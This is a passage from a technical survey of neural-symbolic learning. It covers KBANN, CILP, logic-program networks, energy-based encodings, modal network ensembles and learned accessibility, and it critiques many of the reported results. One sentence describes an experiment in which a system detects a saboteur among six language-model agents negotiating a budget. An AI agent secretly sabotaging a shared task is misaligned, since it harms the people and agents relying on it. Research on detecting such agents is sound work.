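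The effect of the starting weights was harder to isolate, and the authors say they could not devise a direct test. Instead, they tested whether KBANN's advantage comes from connecting the network to the right inputs. In a standard network with one hidden layer, they linked the hidden units only to the inputs that the rules mention, which left about a quarter of the usual links. They then restored the missing links at random, 5 percent at a time.

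With no links restored, this network was worse than both KBANN and the standard network. With 5 percent restored, it was better than the standard network, and it did best at 15 percent. Focusing almost entirely on the inputs in the rules therefore helped, as long as the network also received a few others. But even at its best, this network made significantly more errors than KBANN.

Towell and Shavlik conclude that KBANN needs both the layout and the weights, because together they give the network ready-made intermediate concepts, such as a detector for the region around position −35. The first test supports this well, but the second is weaker evidence because it shows only that choosing inputs is not enough. It doesn't show what the compiled weights would contribute in a network with a different layout.

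### Tests with damaged rules

The promoter rules were useful even though they classified no promoter correctly, so Towell and Shavlik tested how much worse the rules could get and still be useful. They damaged the rules at random in several ways, compiled the damaged rules into a network, trained it and compared it with a standard network.

| Damage to the rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Inverting conditions ("A" becomes "not A" or the reverse) | Worse than a standard network once the damage reached 30 percent |
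| Adding irrelevant conditions | Still better than a standard network with one added for every two original conditions |
| Deleting whole rules | Still better than a standard network with up to 10 percent deleted |
| Adding random rules | Little effect |

Dropping conditions did less harm than inverting them. The result for random rules is weak evidence about KBANN's robustness, as the authors recognise. A random rule had four conditions on average, and four random letters match only one sequence in 256, so most of these rules probably applied to no example.

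Some of these differences may arise because training has to move some weights farther than others. To remove an irrelevant condition, training must lower its weight from 4 to about 0. To repair an inverted condition, it must move the weight twice as far, from −4 to 4, and until then the unit responds in the wrong direction. To restore a dropped condition, it must raise a weight from 0 to 4, but it must first find the right input among the 228 that encode the sequence.

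Towell and Shavlik advise rule writers to include any condition or rule that might be useful, but to leave out anything that is definitely false. KBANN works best with rules that are too strict, and both sets of DNA rules happened to be too strict. Noordewier did not know this when he wrote them, and Towell and Shavlik discovered it only later. They also say the promoter theory could have been up to 30 percent more incorrect and still have helped. This is too generous as a general statement, because they report a benefit from theories with missing rules only up to 10 percent.

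### Partial matches

*Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* (Donoho and Rendell, 1995) argued that KBANN's strength may have little to do with neural networks as such. Rules that are too strict may be so useful because training can easily loosen them. Lowering a unit's bias is enough to turn its compiled rule into an M-of-N rule, which accepts partial matches. For a rule with six conditions, lowering the bias from 22 to 14 changes the requirement from all six to at least four. A system limited to ordinary rules has no such simple way to make this change.

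This would explain EITHER's weak results. In a run that Donoho and Rendell examined, an EITHER-like system could not repair the rules for the −10 region or for the conformation by adding and dropping conditions. It effectively removed both groups and then tried to relearn the lost knowledge from the examples. NEITHER-MofN, a later version of EITHER, can also lower the number of conditions that a rule requires. With this one addition, it achieved results comparable to KBANN's on promoters and ran much faster.

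Donoho and Rendell then built a system that keeps partial matching but has no neural network. It scores each condition 1 if true and −1 if false. An "and" receives the average of its parts' scores, an "or" receives the highest of them, and a "not" reverses the sign. For example, if a sequence matches four of the six letters in one rule for the −35 region, that rule scores (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If it matches four of the five letters in another, that rule scores 0.60, so the region scores at least 0.60. The system passes these scores to C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, which can combine them in a new way.

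The method Donoho and Rendell tested made fewer errors than KBANN on promoters, except with the smallest training sets. On splice junctions it was slightly worse, perhaps because KBANN can give each condition its own weight. The comparison is not exact, since they took KBANN's results from Towell and Shavlik and had no confidence intervals for those results. They also tested each part of the promoter theory separately. The rules for either contact region improved on plain C4.5, but the conformation rules made no significant difference.

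Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* describes an even simpler experiment that used no learning. Ortega removed the conformation rules and allowed each remaining rule to apply even if a fixed number of its letters did not match. The table shows the results for the 106 sequences.

| Mismatches allowed per rule | Promoters missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
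| 0 | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

Allowing two mismatches turns a useless classifier into one that is right 93.4 percent of the time. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the best setting was chosen using the same sequences on which accuracy was measured. The decision to drop the conformation rules also drew on earlier experiments with these data, as well as on an expert's advice. To get a fairer estimate, Ortega had a program choose the number of mismatches from training examples and tested it on other sequences. It was right 88.7 percent of the time with 10 training examples and 92.5 percent with 85. KBANN's error rate of 7.5 percent with 80 examples matches the latter result, although the two tests split the data differently.

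Ortega's program learns a single whole number, while KBANN adjusts hundreds of weights. This counts against Shavlik's explanation that KBANN does better than symbolic systems because it searches a continuous space of weights. For promoters, at least, the rules already contained most of the information, and a learner only had to apply them less strictly. Splice junctions provide better evidence for adjustable weights, but the advantage there was small, and a standard network overtook KBANN once it had enough data.

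### Promoter and splice-site recognition in 2025 and 2026

Biologists now recognise these sites mainly with much larger networks that learn from data without hand-written sequence rules compiled into them. SpliceAI, which the sequencing company Illumina introduced in 2019, classifies each position as a donor, an acceptor or neither, as KBANN did, but it uses about 10,000 letters of surrounding sequence instead of 60. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million letters as input and predicts splice sites along with gene activity and other properties. For promoters, researchers often train a language model on large amounts of unlabelled DNA and then fine-tune it on known promoters.

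Hand-written rules still help interpret mutations. Nearly all introns begin with GT and end with AG, and clinical guidelines treat a change to any of these four letters as strong evidence that a mutation disrupts the gene. Noordewier's splice-junction rules required the same four letters.

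## Networks that compute one inference step of a logic program

A KBANN network needs as many layers as the longest chain of rules, and its signal weakens from layer to layer. Hölldobler and Kalinke's network always has three layers. One pass through it computes one inference step, and feeding the output back in as input computes the next. The approach became known as the core method, where the core is the three-layer network without its feedback links. According to Bader and colleagues, the Dresden group developed it independently of KBANN.

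### The immediate-consequence operator

Let I be a set of statements that we assume to be true, and assume that all others are false. The immediate-consequence operator T_P takes I and returns the conclusion of every rule in the program P whose conditions all hold:

    T_P(I) = { A : P contains a rule A ← L1, …, Ln whose conditions all hold in I }

A fact has no conditions, so it is always in the result. Any other statement in I is kept only if some rule derives it again.

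If the lamp program also contains the facts *mains* and *switched_on*, T_P maps the empty set to {mains, switched_on}. A second application adds *powered*, a third adds *lit*, and a fourth changes nothing. A set that T_P returns unchanged is a fixed point, and this one completely describes the lamp.

Being a fixed point is a stricter requirement than obeying the rules. Without the two facts, the set {lit} violates no rule, but no rule supports lit either. T_P({lit}) is the empty set, so {lit} is not a fixed point. Logicians therefore call fixed points supported models. Hitzler and colleagues explain that these are exactly the situations allowed by Clark's reading of a program, in which a conclusion holds if and only if at least one of its rules applies.

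### The three-layer network

The Dresden papers often use this small program:

    p
    r ← p, not q
    r ← not p, q

The last two rules make r true when exactly one of p and q is true, like the lamp with two staircase switches. Hölldobler and Kalinke's construction, as Hitzler and colleagues present it, uses hard-threshold units:

1. Create one input unit and one output unit for every atom, that is, for every elementary statement in the program. Each has a threshold of 0.5.
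2. Create one hidden unit for every rule. Link it to the output unit for the rule's conclusion with weight 1.
3. Link the input unit for each condition to the rule's hidden unit, with weight 1 if the condition is positive and −1 if it is negated.
4. Set the hidden unit's threshold to the number of positive conditions minus 0.5.
5. Link each output unit back to the input unit for the same atom with weight 1.

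The example has three atoms and three rules, so its network has nine units. The hidden units are:

| Rule | Weight from p | Weight from q | Threshold | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | none | none | −0.5 | p |
| r ← p, not q | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | r |
| r ← not p, q | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | r |

The unit for the fact p always fires, because its input is always 0 and its threshold is −0.5. In the first pass all the network's inputs are off, so only this unit fires and the output is {p}. The feedback links then switch on the input for p. In the second pass the unit for r ← p, not q receives 1, which exceeds its threshold, and the output is {p, r}. Because r is not a condition of any rule, the third pass gives {p, r} again, and the network has reached the fixed point.

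The thresholds equal KBANN's biases with ω = 1. A weight this small is enough here because every unit outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no error can build up.

Hitzler and colleagues state the general theorem that for every propositional program, there is a three-layer network that computes T_P. In the proof, a hidden unit fires exactly when all conditions of its rule hold, and an output unit fires exactly when at least one of its hidden units has fired, which matches the definition of T_P. The theorem covers programs with circular rules, which KBANN cannot translate.

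The hidden layer is necessary even for programs without negation, for the same reason that KBANN gives each rule its own unit. If inputs were linked directly to outputs, a mix of conditions from different rules could turn on the conclusion even when no single rule was satisfied.

*Neural logic programs and neural nets* (2024) starts from nets instead of programs. It defines logic programs assembled from neurons and proves that they are equivalent to neural nets.

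### When the iteration settles

For an acyclic program, the network with feedback settles on the same fixed point from any starting state. The atoms of such a program can be numbered so that every condition has a lower number than its conclusion. Atoms numbered 1 have no conditions, so their values are correct after one pass. Atoms numbered 2 depend only on those, so their values are correct after two passes, and so on. In the example, p and q have number 1 and r has number 2. From the incorrect starting state {p, q, r}, the network moves to {p} and then to {p, r}.

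The published proof defines the distance between two sets of atoms as 2^−n, where n is the lowest number assigned to an atom that is in only one of the sets. Applying T_P to both sets at least halves this distance. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T_P therefore has exactly one fixed point, and applying T_P repeatedly to any starting set approaches it. A simpler proof would be enough for a finite program, but this one extends to programs with infinitely many atoms.

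Circular rules can prevent the network from settling. Hölldobler, in *The Core Method*, a set of lecture slides, gives this example:

    p ← not q
    q ← not p

From the empty set, the rules p ← not q and q ← not p both apply, so the network moves to {p, q}. Neither rule applies there, so it returns to the empty set and keeps alternating between the two states. {p} and {q} are both fixed points, and a network that starts in either stays there. The oscillation arises because all units update at the same time. If p changed first, the rule for q would no longer apply and the network would settle on {p}. The single rule p ← not p has no fixed point, so its network never settles.

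Circular rules without negation cause fewer problems. With the rules a ← b and b ← a, a network that starts from {a} alternates between {a} and {b}, but one that starts from the empty set stays there. Krzysztof Apt and Maarten van Emden proved in 1982 that a program without negation always has a least fixed point, which one can reach by starting from the empty set.

A network for m atoms and n rules has 2m + n units, and it computes T_P in two time steps however many rules there are. Settling can take much longer, because in a chain such as A1, A2 ← A1, A3 ← A2 and so on, each round adds only one atom. A round takes three steps, two through the network and one back, so n rules can need 3n steps. Up to a constant factor, that is no faster than an ordinary sequential computer. Hitzler and colleagues point out that this is expected, because computer scientists think parallel machines cannot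 greatly speed up the problem of working out what follows from such rules. Parallel hardware does help when many atoms can be derived in the same round. For example, if half the atoms are facts and each of the others follows from one of them, the network settles in five steps regardless of size.

### What CILP changed

Backpropagation cannot train hard-threshold units, so the Dresden network could reason but not learn by the standard method. In CILP, Garcez and Zaverucha kept its layout and replaced the hidden and output units with bipolar sigmoid units, whose activation runs from −1 to 1:

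    activation = 2 / (1 + e^−β(net input − bias)) − 1

The slope β is usually 1. A smooth unit never outputs exactly 1 or −1, so CILP uses a threshold A_min, a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. As França describes in his 2012 thesis, a unit counts as true if its activation is at least A_min, false if it is at most −A_min, and unknown otherwise.

The weights and biases must ensure that no unit ends up in between. Let k be the number of conditions in a rule, positive or negated, let μ be the number of rules for a conclusion, and let K be the largest of all these numbers in the program. França, Zaverucha and Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, give the formulas for the weight W and the biases, and França's thesis gives the bound on A_min:

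    A_min > (K − 1) / (K + 1)

    W ≥ (2/β) × [ln(1 + A_min) − ln(1 − A_min)] / [K(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1]

    bias of a hidden unit  =  W × (1 + A_min)(k − 1) / 2

    bias of an output unit =  W × (1 + A_min)(1 − μ) / 2

The formulas come from the worst cases. When all k conditions of a rule hold, the net input is lowest if each barely counts as true, which gives kA_min W. When one condition fails, the net input is highest if that condition barely counts as false and the other k − 1 are fully satisfied, which gives (k − 1)W − A_min W. The bias is halfway between these two values. The bound on A_min ensures that the first value is larger than the second, and the bound on W makes the gap wide enough that the activation is at least A_min when all conditions hold and at most −A_min when one fails. The same reasoning gives the output bias, where the worst cases are one barely true rule among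 fully false ones and a set of rules that are all barely false.

In the example, the longest rule has two conditions and r has two rules, so K = 2 and A_min must exceed 1/3. With A_min = 0.5 and β = 1, W must be at least 4.39. Taking W = 4.5 gives these biases:

| Unit | k or μ | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, p | k = 0 | −3.375 |
| Hidden, each rule for r | k = 2 | 3.375 |
| Output, p | μ = 1 | 0 |
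| Output, r | μ = 2 | −3.375 |

CILP creates output units only for conclusions, so q has none. It adds a feedback link only where a conclusion is also a condition, which here is true only of p. The input for q therefore keeps the value the user gives it.

The inputs for p and q both start at −1. The fact's hidden unit outputs 0.93 and the two units for r output −0.93, so the output for p is 0.97 and the output for r is −0.99. The network has derived {p}. In the next pass, the input for p is 0.97. The unit for r ← p, not q outputs 0.99, the other unit for r outputs almost exactly −1, and the output for r rises to 0.93. All later passes give the same values, so the network has settled on {p, r}, as the threshold version did.

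The choice of A_min strongly affects how large the weight W must be. W must be at least 71 when A_min is 0.34, just above the limit, but 3.2 is enough when A_min is 0.75.

### Any number of conditions and rules

KBANN's translation assumes that true conditions arrive as values close to 1, and it fails when many small shortfalls add up. CILP assumes only that they arrive as values of at least A_min, and its formulas ensure that a unit's output for "true" is also at least A_min. The same assumption therefore holds for the next unit and the next pass, so the signal does not fade however long the chain of reasoning is. This works for any K, because A_min can always be chosen between (K − 1)/(K + 1) and 1, with a finite W to match.

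The required weight also grows slowly. Choosing A_min = 1 − 1/K simplifies the bound, for β = 1, to W ≥ 2 ln(2K − 1) / (1 − 1/K):

| Most conditions per rule or rules per conclusion (K) | A_min | Smallest W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10.7 |

Hölldobler illustrates KBANN's problem with two rules that each have ten conditions and an intermediate conclusion. Either intermediate conclusion is enough to establish a final conclusion s. One condition in each rule is false, so s should be false, but the two rules' units together turn on the unit for s. This happens only if the weight ω is below about 2.2. At KBANN's usual setting of 4, the unit for s outputs 0.26, which correctly counts as false, and the error requires at least five rules with one false condition each.

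His slides also describe a more general remedy, which Sebastian Bader developed in his doctoral thesis. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, so can a unit's net input minus its bias. Multiplying the unit's weights and bias by a large enough number then moves every possible value out of the undecided zone. In Hölldobler's example, a unit's output has to reach 0.8 to count as true, but the smallest positive value gives an output of only 0.197. Multiplying by about 5.5 raises that output to 0.8. This works for any unit with an S-shaped activation function, not only those in CILP.

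CILP's reliability makes its networks harder to train. A bipolar input covers a range of 2, from −1 to 1, while KBANN's inputs cover a range of 1, so a CILP weight of 4.5 has the same effect as a KBANN weight of 9. At that weight, little of the error signal passes through a hidden unit whose output is near its minimum or maximum. França and colleagues had this problem when they applied CILP to rules with many conditions. The starting weights could become so large that the slope of the activation function was almost zero, which prevented proper training.

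Their successor system, CILP++, divides all weights and biases in a layer by a common factor before training. The factor is the largest weight in the network times the square root of the number of units in the layer below. They describe this as preserving the integrity of the background knowledge, but the division removes the guarantee that the formulas provide. In the example, it reduces the weights from 4.5 to 0.71 in the hidden layer and 0.58 in the output layer. The output for r is then 0.12 when p is true and q is false, and 0.07 when both are false. Both values are positive and count as unknown, so training would have to restore the distinction that the original weights made between the two cases.

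### Training a CILP network

Before training, CILP adds links with near-zero weights and, optionally, extra hidden units to its network, much as KBANN does. Backpropagation then adjusts everything except the feedback links, which keep a weight of 1 and are used only for inference. The error signal crosses only one hidden layer, however long the chains of rules are, whereas in KBANN it crosses one for each level of the theory.

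However, CILP needs more information about each example than KBANN does. In KBANN, an intermediate conclusion such as *powered* is a hidden unit, and training can give it whatever values help the network fit the examples. In CILP, it is both an output and an input, so it needs a value even if the examples mention only the switches and the lamp. França writes that CILP fills in such missing values by logical inference before training starts. If the expert's rules for *powered* are wrong, these values can be wrong too, and the network is then trained on them.

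### Results on DNA and power-plant faults

Garcez and Zaverucha tested CILP on the same two DNA problems as KBANN. França reports that CILP reached 92.8 percent accuracy on promoters, against 92.0 percent for KBANN, and that both systems reached 94.8 percent on splice junctions. The promoter set has 106 sequences, so CILP's lead of 0.8 percentage points amounts to less than one sequence.

A later test makes even that lead doubtful. França and colleagues ran CILP again on the promoters, leaving out one sequence at a time. CILP scored 92.48 percent and CILP++ 92.41 percent, or about eight errors each. KBANN made half as many in the early leave-one-out round that Harley and colleagues list. The implementations differed, so this does not prove that KBANN is better, but the promoter data give no good reason to think that CILP's more careful translation improves accuracy. The promoter rules are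 also a poor test of that translation, because they are short enough for KBANN to translate correctly.

*Experiments on Theory Refinement*, a chapter in the book *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, claims only that CILP was at least as accurate as KBANN and plain backpropagation on new sequences, but reports that it was considerably better than both on the training examples. The training result shows that the network could fit the data, which is useful for a system with large starting weights, but a closer fit to known examples does not make the rules more accurate.

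The other application was fault diagnosis in a simplified power plant with two generators, two transformers and two transmission lines. Garcez and colleagues worked on it with an engineer from CEPEL, a Brazilian centre for electricity research. Each line has six alarms and each transformer has three. The alarms indicate conditions such as an open circuit breaker, too much current or a fault close to the plant, and the network has to infer the fault from them. For example, three alarms from line 1 (breaker open, phase over-current and "instantaneous") together indicate a short circuit between phases near the plant. The team extended CILP to handle explicit negation, which the background knowledge needed.

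Alarms sometimes fail, so the team tested the network on 92 single-fault patterns and 70 multiple-fault patterns, each missing one expected alarm. The network diagnosed 97 percent of them correctly. A compiled rule that required all three alarms would not fire if one were missing, so training probably produced much of this accuracy by loosening the rules, as it did with KBANN's promoter rules.

Garcez and colleagues call the results preliminary. They compared CILP with a plain backpropagation network only on how quickly the training error fell, and CILP's fell faster over about 50 iterations. They give no accuracy for the plain network, so it is unknown whether the rules made diagnosis more accurate. The noise was also of the easiest kind, since some alarms were missing but none were false. They also wanted the system to explain its diagnoses, but left extracting rules from the trained network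 for future work.

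## Encoding exceptions, possibility and time

In CILP's basic rules, "not broken" holds whenever the program fails to prove *broken*. This default negation is risky when information is incomplete. D'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2009), in *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning*, illustrate the risk with John McCarthy's example of a school bus at a railway crossing:

    cross ← not train

The bus crosses if nobody has reported a train, even if nobody has looked. A safer rule uses classical negation, written ¬, which holds only if the program contains or derives it:

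    cross ← ¬train

The bus now waits until ¬train is established. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined the meaning of programs with both kinds of negation. Such a program answers "yes" to a question A if it derives A, "no" if it derives ¬A, and "unknown" if it derives neither.

Their definition is based on answer sets. The test for a candidate set S deletes every rule with a condition "not L" for which L is in S, and removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. It then derives everything that follows from these rules, starting from the empty set. S is an answer set if the result is exactly S. For example, the rules r ← not p and ¬q ← r have the single answer set {r, ¬q}, so r is true, q is false and p is unknown. This test is stricter than being a fixed point. The rule a ← a has the fixed points {} and {a}, but only {} is an answer set, because a can be derived only from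 itself.

The network needs almost no changes, because the translation treats ¬train as a new atom with its own units and then proceeds as before. For an acyclic program, the network settles on a fixed point that is also the only answer set. With circular rules, it may settle on a fixed point that is not an answer set. For example, a network compiled from a ← a keeps a on if it starts that way, although the program's only answer set is empty.

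Because *train* and ¬*train* are separate atoms, nothing in the network marks them as opposites. A network given the fact A and the rules B ← A and ¬B ← A settles with both B and ¬B on. Under Gelfond and Lifschitz's definition, such a contradiction implies every statement in the language. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues prefer to keep the contradiction and treat it as a sign that the network needs more training.

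### Rules that override other rules

An expert may also want one rule to win when two rules conflict:

    guilty ← fingerprints
    ¬guilty ← alibi

To give fingerprints priority, CILP adds a negative link from the first rule's hidden unit to the output unit for ¬guilty. The weight of this link needs care. A CILP unit outputs about −1 when its rule does not apply, and through a negative link this raises the net input of ¬guilty. If the link is too strong, a suspect with no alibi counts as not guilty. With ordinary weights of 6, A_min = 0.8 and a bias of 5 for ¬guilty, the link's weight must lie between −4.0 and −7.6. A weight of −6 gives these results if the hidden units output exactly 1 or −1:

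| Fingerprints | Alibi | Net input minus bias | Output for ¬guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 7 | 1.00 |
| yes | yes | −5 | −0.99 |
| no | no | −5 | −0.99 |
| yes | no | −17 | −1.00 |

These links make rules easier to write but do not let the network express anything new, since the rule ¬guilty ← alibi, not fingerprints has the same effect. They also cover only conflicts between rules with opposite conclusions. But they help in interpreting trained networks. A basic CILP network starts with no negative links from hidden to output units, but training can create them, and priorities give such links a logical meaning.

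### Formulas as energy

KBANN and CILP compute conclusions from conditions. In the early 1990s, Gadi Pinkas instead used symmetric networks, in which each link has the same weight in both directions. Every pattern of activation in such a network has an energy, and units switch on or off when doing so lowers it. Pinkas chose the weights so that the lowest-energy patterns are exactly the models of a formula, meaning the assignments of true and false that satisfy it.

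We can encode the rule b ← a as the energy a(1 − b), or a − ab, which equals 1 when a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. If we fix a at 1, the network lowers its energy by setting b to 1. If we fix b at 0, the network sets a to 0, an inference that a KBANN or CILP network compiled from this rule cannot make. A rule with two conditions, b ← a, c, has the energy ac(1 − b), which contains a product of three units. The network then needs either a link that joins three units or an extra hidden unit.

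Pinkas proved that one can efficiently find a suitable energy function for every propositional formula. He also proved that every such energy function corresponds to a formula, although finding the formula can be slow. A network may still fail to reach the lowest energy, because it can get stuck in a state that no single change improves. Pinkas also handled exceptions by assigning penalties to rules, so that the best state is the one that breaks the least important rules. Learning the penalties from examples received less attention.

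Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Logical Boltzmann Machines*, avoided three-way links by using a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one visible and one hidden layer and links only between the two. They first rewrite the formula as a list of alternatives of which at most one can hold at a time. "a or b", for example, becomes "a, or b and not a". Each alternative j gets a hidden unit h_j, and the energy is

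    E = − Σ_j h_j × (T_j − F_j − P_j + ε),   with 0 < ε < 1

Here P_j is the number of positive conditions in the alternative, T_j is how many of them are true, and F_j is how many of its negated statements are true. If the alternative holds, the bracket equals ε, and switching on h_j lowers the energy by ε. Otherwise the bracket is negative, and the energy is lower with h_j off. With ε = ½, each hidden unit has the same bias as a KBANN rule unit with ω = 1.

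The lamp with two staircase switches has four permitted states, one for each combination of switch positions, so its network needs four hidden units. The lowest energy is −0.5 for a permitted state and 0 for any other. If we fix the lamp as lit and the first switch as up, the network can infer that the second is down.

The number of hidden units grows with the number of alternatives. A plain "or" of n statements needs n units, but a formula that requires a full truth table can need up to 2^n.

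Tran and d'Avila Garcez proved that minimising the energy is equivalent to satisfying the formula. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) tested the network's search on an easy formula with 30 variables, which required twenty of them to be true along with at least one of the other ten. A person can list its 1,023 solutions directly. The network found them all after 7.5 million random samples, which is 0.75 percent of about a billion possible assignments, but about 7,000 samples for each solution. Tran and colleagues say that the method handles up to about 100 variables, well below what ordinary logic solvers can do. The learning results are more encouraging, as the network did better than a symbolic learner, CILP++ and a plain restricted Boltzmann machine on five of seven datasets.

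### One network per possible world

Modal logic adds two operators to ordinary logic, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Their meaning depends on a set of possible worlds and an accessibility relation, which specifies which worlds are possible from each world. □A is true in a world if A is true in every world accessible from it, and ◇A is true if A is true in at least one of them. A world can also be a moment in time or a situation that an agent considers possible.

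D'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, in *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming*, represent each world by a CILP network. □A and ◇A get their own units, and links between the networks do the following:

- If □A is on, they turn on A in every accessible world.
- If ◇A is on, they turn on A in one accessible world, which the designer chooses.
- If A is on in every accessible world, an "and" unit turns on □A.
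- If A is on in at least one accessible world, an "or" unit turns on ◇A.

Suppose worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1, and the rules are:

    world 1:  r ← ◇s        □q ← r
    world 2:  s
    world 3:  ◇p ← q

The fact s activates ◇s in world 1, which activates r and then □q. In turn, □q activates q in worlds 2 and 3, and q activates ◇p in world 3.

The thresholds of the "and" and "or" units must match the number of worlds that feed them. In their 2009 book, d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay use this example but set the thresholds for three worlds. Only world 2 feeds the "or" unit for ◇s, so with the printed threshold of −1.6, that unit would fire even if s were false. The final answer is still right because s is a fact.

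They prove that for every modal program, some ensemble of networks computes its modal immediate-consequence operator, which is T_P extended by the four kinds of link. The proof does not guarantee that the results fit the definition of possibility. In the example, no world is accessible from world 3, so ◇p cannot be true there by definition, but the ensemble still turns on ◇p because a rule derives it. The ensemble is guaranteed to settle only if applying the operator repeatedly eventually stops changing the result, and the choice of world for each ◇ statement can affect the outcome. With five such statements and ten accessible worlds for each, there are 100,000 possible combinations of choices.

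*A Connectionist Model for Constructive Modal Reasoning* (Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2005) proved a similar result for intuitionistic modal programs. Intuitionistic logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Its worlds are stages of growing knowledge, and whatever holds at one stage also holds at all later ones. *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (2025) proved an exact correspondence between combinations of modal logics and combinations of networks. All these theorems concern what networks can represent, not whether training will find the right weights.

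### The muddy children

Each child in a group can see whether the others have mud on their faces but cannot see her own face. An adult announces that at least one child is muddy and then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that she herself is muddy. The children answer truthfully and at the same time. If k children are muddy, all k of them say yes in round k.

To solve the puzzle, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, in *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, use one network per child per round. Let p1 mean that child 1 is muddy, q2 that at least two children are muddy, and K1 that child 1 knows something. With three children, child 1 has these rules in every round:

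    K1 p1 ← K1 q1, K1 ¬p2, K1 ¬p3
    K1 p1 ← K1 q2, K1 ¬p2
    K1 p1 ← K1 q2, K1 ¬p3
    K1 p1 ← K1 q3

Two more rules connect the rounds. If none of K1 p1, K2 p2 and K3 p3 is on in round 1, then K1 q2 turns on in round 2. If none is on in round 2, then K1 q3 turns on in round 3. The other children have matching rules, and through further links each child knows which of the others are muddy.

Suppose that children 1 and 2 are muddy and child 3 is clean:

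| Round | Known to all | Child 1 | Child 2 | Child 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q1 | K1 p1 off | K2 p2 off | K3 p3 off |
| 2 | q2 | K1 p1 on, from q2 and ¬p3 | K2 p2 on, from q2 and ¬p3 | K3 p3 off |

Two children now know that they are muddy, so the rule for q3 does not apply in round 3. If all three were muddy, everyone would say no twice, q3 would turn on in round 3, and all three would say yes.

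The networks carry out this reasoning correctly, but a person had to work out the hardest step, that a round of silence means there is one more muddy child, and write it into the rules. The rules are also incomplete, because none of them lets child 3 conclude that she is clean.

In their 2009 book, d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay also trained one child's network from the puzzle to decide whether she was muddy, using 32 examples and testing on four at a time. Networks that started with random weights were right 84.37 percent of the time, and networks that started with the first of the four rules were right 93.75 percent of the time. That is 27 correct answers versus 30, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training changed only the weights inside each network and left the links between networks fixed, so the test involved no learning about possibility or time. The book leaves the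 extraction of modal rules from trained ensembles to future work.

### How the networks grow

The number of networks is the number of agents times the number of time steps. For n children and up to n rounds, that is n². The rules grow much faster. A child who knows that at least k children are muddy can conclude that she is muddy if she sees n − k clean faces, and the rules must list every possible set of n − k faces. This adds up to 2^(n−1) rules per child per round, each with its own hidden unit:

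| Children | Networks | Hidden units for these rules | Hidden units with M-of-N rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 36 | 27 |
| 5 | 25 | 400 | 125 |
| 10 | 100 | 51,200 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 400 | about 210 million | 8,000 |

The last column assumes that one unit can count the clean faces, as KBANN's M-of-N units can. Most of the growth therefore comes from how the rules are written rather than from the number of agents and rounds.

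If every world is accessible from every other, the number of links also grows with the square of the number of worlds. An "and" unit that takes input from many worlds needs a higher A_min, just as a rule with many conditions does, and therefore larger weights that are harder to train.

In 2015, d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues still recommended modal logic as a compromise in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. It is more expressive than propositional logic, but a computer can always decide whether a formula is valid.

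### Learning the links between worlds

In the early modal ensembles, the designer fixed the accessibility relation in advance, as *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out. Sulc and Naddour (2025), in *Modal Logic Neural Networks*, made it trainable. They give each pair of worlds an accessibility A between 0 and 1, and each statement a degree of truth V in each world. In simplified form, their two modal units compute:

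    □φ = the smallest value of (1 − A) + V over all worlds
    ◇φ = the largest value of A + V − 1 over all worlds

Suppose φ has truth 0.9 in world 2 and 0.1 in world 3, and their accessibilities from world 1 are 1 and 0.2. Then □φ in world 1 is 0.9, because world 3 is only weakly accessible. If training raises the accessibility of world 3 to 1, □φ falls to 0.1. The system tracks a lower and an upper bound for each truth value. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the rules contradict the current links between worlds, and training adjusts the links or the truth values to remove the contradiction.

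Sulc and Naddour contrast this with connectionist modal logic, whose accessibility relation they describe as entangled in hidden states. That description does not fit the ensembles above, where the relation is visible as links between networks. The advance over those ensembles is that training can change the relation.

Large numbers of worlds remain a problem. Training needs a smooth approximation of the minimum, whose error can reach τ ln n for n worlds, where the setting τ controls the smoothness. With τ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.21 for 8 worlds but can reach 0.99 for 20,000, which would make the result useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Sulc and Naddour limit the error by keeping only the strongest links, but finding those links exactly means scoring every pair of worlds, so the total computation still grows with the square of the number of worlds.

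The modal units did little to improve accuracy in the experiments. In one, the system had to find a saboteur among six language-model agents negotiating a budget. It outperformed a language-model judge by a wide margin in two of three scenarios, but the ready-made text classifier that supplied its inputs did just as well alone. In another, which treated 48,299 engine readings as worlds, the system was slightly worse than logistic regression at detecting engines close to failure.

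Graph colouring, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, gave better results. This constraint is a modal rule if "accessible" means "neighbouring": if a point is red, no accessible point is red. With a known graph, the system solved 29 of 30 problems, as did a graph neural network, while a version without the modal units solved 18. Sulc and Naddour then gave the system only 60 valid colourings of a hidden 16-point graph. It recovered all 11 links and added no false ones.

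## From propositions to objects and relations

A KBANN or CILP network needs a separate unit for every statement about every object. John McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, called this restriction a "propositional fixation". His short commentary, which appeared in print in 1988, discussed a network that David Rumelhart and colleagues had built to recognise types of room. Its inputs described one room at a time, for example whether the room contained a stove. But some rooms are defined by their neighbours. A butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room:

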